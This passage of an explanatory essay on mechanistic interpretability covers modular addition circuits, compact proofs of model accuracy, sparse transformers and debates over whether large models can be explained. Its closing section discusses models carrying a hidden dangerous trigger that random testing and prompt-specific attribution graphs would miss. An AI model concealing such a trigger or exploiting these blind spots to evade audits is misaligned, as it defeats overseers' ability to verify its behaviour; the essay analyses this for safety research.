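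The same experiment shows how little behaviour can reveal about a mechanism. Early in training, the network memorised its training examples. Over roughly the next 8,000 passes through the data, its training and test losses stayed flat while the network gradually shifted from memorisation to the circular mechanism. Copies of the network from the beginning and end of this period would give the same answers on the training data but compute them differently. The circular mechanism also depended on a penalty on large weights or some similar pressure, without which the network did not learn to generalise.

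### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 account left out an important step, how the ReLUs in the MLP do the trigonometry. It described only the MLP's inputs and outputs, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

It was also unclear which trigonometric method the networks use. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the original mechanism the Clock and reported that similar networks often use another, the Pizza. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza adds the two points as vectors from the centre of the circle. Their sum points halfway between them, and the MLP then doubles its angle. If the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle, the vectors cancel and that frequency gives no information. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

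Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP doubles the angle. The correct result is the area under a curve, and each ReLU unit contributes roughly one thin rectangle of that area. In a network trained on addition modulo 59, this sum differed from the exact area by 3 to 5 per cent. They also explained why the Clock formula matched the outputs of this supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did. Weaker waves at twice each main frequency fill in where the arrows cancel.

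Two later papers questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows down the possible answers, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

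Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency lay on the same flat disc, with two directions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

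He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, say that earlier work had not fully explained how neurons combine to produce the correct answer. In their networks, which have one hidden layer and no attention, each neuron gives a noisy signal at a single frequency. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the output layer adds them up. The paper's proof covers units that square their input, although its main experiments used ReLUs.

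All these accounts describe the network with a small number of waves, so the explanation stayed short through every revision. But even for a task that can be stated in one line, a formula that explained 95 per cent of the outputs in 2023 did not establish how the network produced them.

### What a mechanism can prove

A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the integer just below it, then copy what they attend to.

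There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, few enough to test them all. The other proofs save computation by using knowledge of the mechanism and assuming the worst about whatever that knowledge doesn't explain.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately and test only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
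| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for explanations, because a tighter guarantee reflects accuracy and a shorter proof reflects simplicity. By this test, the explanation of the small transformers is useful but incomplete. It cuts the work by a factor of about four million while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points, but shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee quickly. Yip and colleagues found a similar trade-off in modular addition. A proof that did not check every input could guarantee only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, although the true error was at most 5 per cent.

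The guarantees weaken because small unexplained errors can add up. Suppose ten components each add an error of 10 per cent. If the errors point in unrelated directions, the total is about 32 per cent. In the worst case, each error enlarges the previous ones, and the total is about 160 per cent. A proof must use the worst-case figure unless it shows that the errors do not compound this way.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason for a network's simple behaviour. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because the smoothness of deep networks seems to depend on there being no such reason. In the random ReLU networks and small Pythia models described earlier, the layers' directions of greatest stretch did not line up. A network can therefore be smooth because of millions of small cancellations that nobody can summarise.

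### Replacing ReLUs with polynomials

Polynomials are easier to read than ReLUs because each coefficient shows how strongly one input, or one product of inputs, affects the result. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with degree-2 polynomials in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

For a single ReLU whose input z follows a bell curve with variance 1, the best quadratic approximation is about

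0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z².

The quadratic explains 97 per cent of the variance in the ReLU's output, compared with 73 per cent for the best straight line, but it fails on rare inputs. At z = −5, the ReLU outputs 0 and the quadratic gives about 2.7. An input that low occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, so the error barely affects the average.

Stacking the approximations brings back the exponential complexity, because each quadratic layer doubles the degree. Twenty layers produce a polynomial of degree about one million. Each layer may be readable alone, but nobody could read the fully expanded formula.

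### Partial accounts of language models

Anthropic's attribution graphs are one of the most developed attempts to trace computation in a language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the MLPs of an 18-layer model. The substitute represents the model's activity as features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. A graph then shows how the active features influence one another and the output.

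The graphs are incomplete in two ways. First, the substitute only approximates the MLPs, so each graph also contains error nodes for what the features miss. *circuit-tracer*, an open version of the tool available on PyPI, includes these nodes in every graph. Second, the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for the chosen prompt, as *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the method, explains. This makes the interactions between features linear, but only for that prompt. The original graphs therefore show what information moves between words but not why the model attends to those words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain the attention patterns.

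According to a summary of the method in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, only about 25 per cent of prompts yield a satisfying insight, and graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

To make the model itself more readable, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They then removed as much of each network as they could while keeping its performance on simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

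A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

The comparison is strong evidence that good performance does not determine how readable a mechanism is, although models with similar losses may compute different functions. It also shows that some behaviours of dense models can be implemented much more readably, whether or not ordinary training produces such implementations. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model.

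### Two readings of partial success

Optimists see these results as the early stage of a science. Interpretability researchers from several companies who reviewed circuit tracing on Neuronpedia compare this work to biology, which studies systems that nobody designed part by part. Biologists learned much about cells long before they could account for every molecule. On this view, error nodes and weak guarantees show how much work remains, and the modular addition network shows that patient work can recover a short algorithm from a network's weights.

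Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, draw the opposite conclusion. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of tracing every part. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

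A large number of weights is, by itself, weak evidence that people can't read a network's mechanism. The modular addition network has about 18 weights for every entry in its table, yet a few lines describe what it does. A decomposition can also be long and still be readable, just as people can understand each article in an encyclopaedia that is too long to remember. Hinton's point is stronger, because modular addition has a short rule that mathematicians already knew, and much of what a language model does may have no such rule.

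Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a short list of features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. These failures show that the methods were poor or incomplete, but they cannot rule out a readable mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can detect and adjust without knowing the mechanism behind them.

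The sparse models are some evidence against the view that such systems are hard to explain however they are designed. But they are new networks trained to be readable, so they do not show that the dense models people use are readable too.

### Rare inputs

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation leaves those cases out. These cases matter most for safety because a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs can still do harm on a few unusual ones.

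Such inputs barely affect the averages discussed earlier, and they are also hard to find by testing. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, about three million random tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the trigger is a particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible strings, and random testing has almost no chance of finding it. Yet the string can be specified in about 166 bits, so the exception adds almost nothing to the length of the function's description. A function can therefore be simple over all possible inputs and still contain a dangerous exception.

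Knowing the mechanism can reveal exceptions that testing would miss. In a Pizza network, the formula shows which pairs of numbers make the arrows cancel, so anyone can work out where a frequency fails without running the network. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the copying step is reliable only for numbers of about 7 and above, so the explanation is in doubt only for the sequences in which all four numbers are smaller than that, about 2,400 of the 16.8 million.

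An explanation checked only on typical data offers no such protection, because the exception may lie in the part it leaves out. Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences and does not identify them. An attribution graph describes only the prompt it was made for, so someone looking for a hidden trigger would already need a prompt that contains it.
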